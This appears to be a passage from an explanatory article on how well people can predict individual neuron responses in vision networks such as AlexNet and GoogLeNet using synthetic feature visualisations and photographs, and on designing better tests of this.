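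The proof concerns the worst case among all possible inputs, including static. Responses to ordinary photographs may be easier to predict, and people did score well above chance on the easiest questions. But a neuron's responses can be hard to predict even when all the inputs are photographs. Gale and colleagues describe an fc6 neuron in AlexNet for which 59 of the 60 most activating photographs showed monarch butterflies. The neuron did not respond at all to 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs in their data. Someone who saw only the top 60 would expect it to respond to every monarch photograph.

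### Using synthetic images alongside photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suggest using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion, and always combining them with other evidence such as photographs. They also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading, so they advise against relying on these to audit a network that somebody else trained.

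Showing people both kinds of image has not yet measurably improved their predictions. In the test with covered photographs, people scored about the same with both kinds as with either kind alone. Combining them still makes sense, because each can correct the other, as photographs did for the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to fur.

That test may not have covered the situations where synthetic images are most useful. Most of its questions didn't require people to separate features that usually occur together, such as a dog's eyes and its face. A better test would use photographs in which such features appear apart. For the lawn mower neuron, people could see both kinds of reference image, then choose between a photograph of a mower on concrete and one of an empty lawn.
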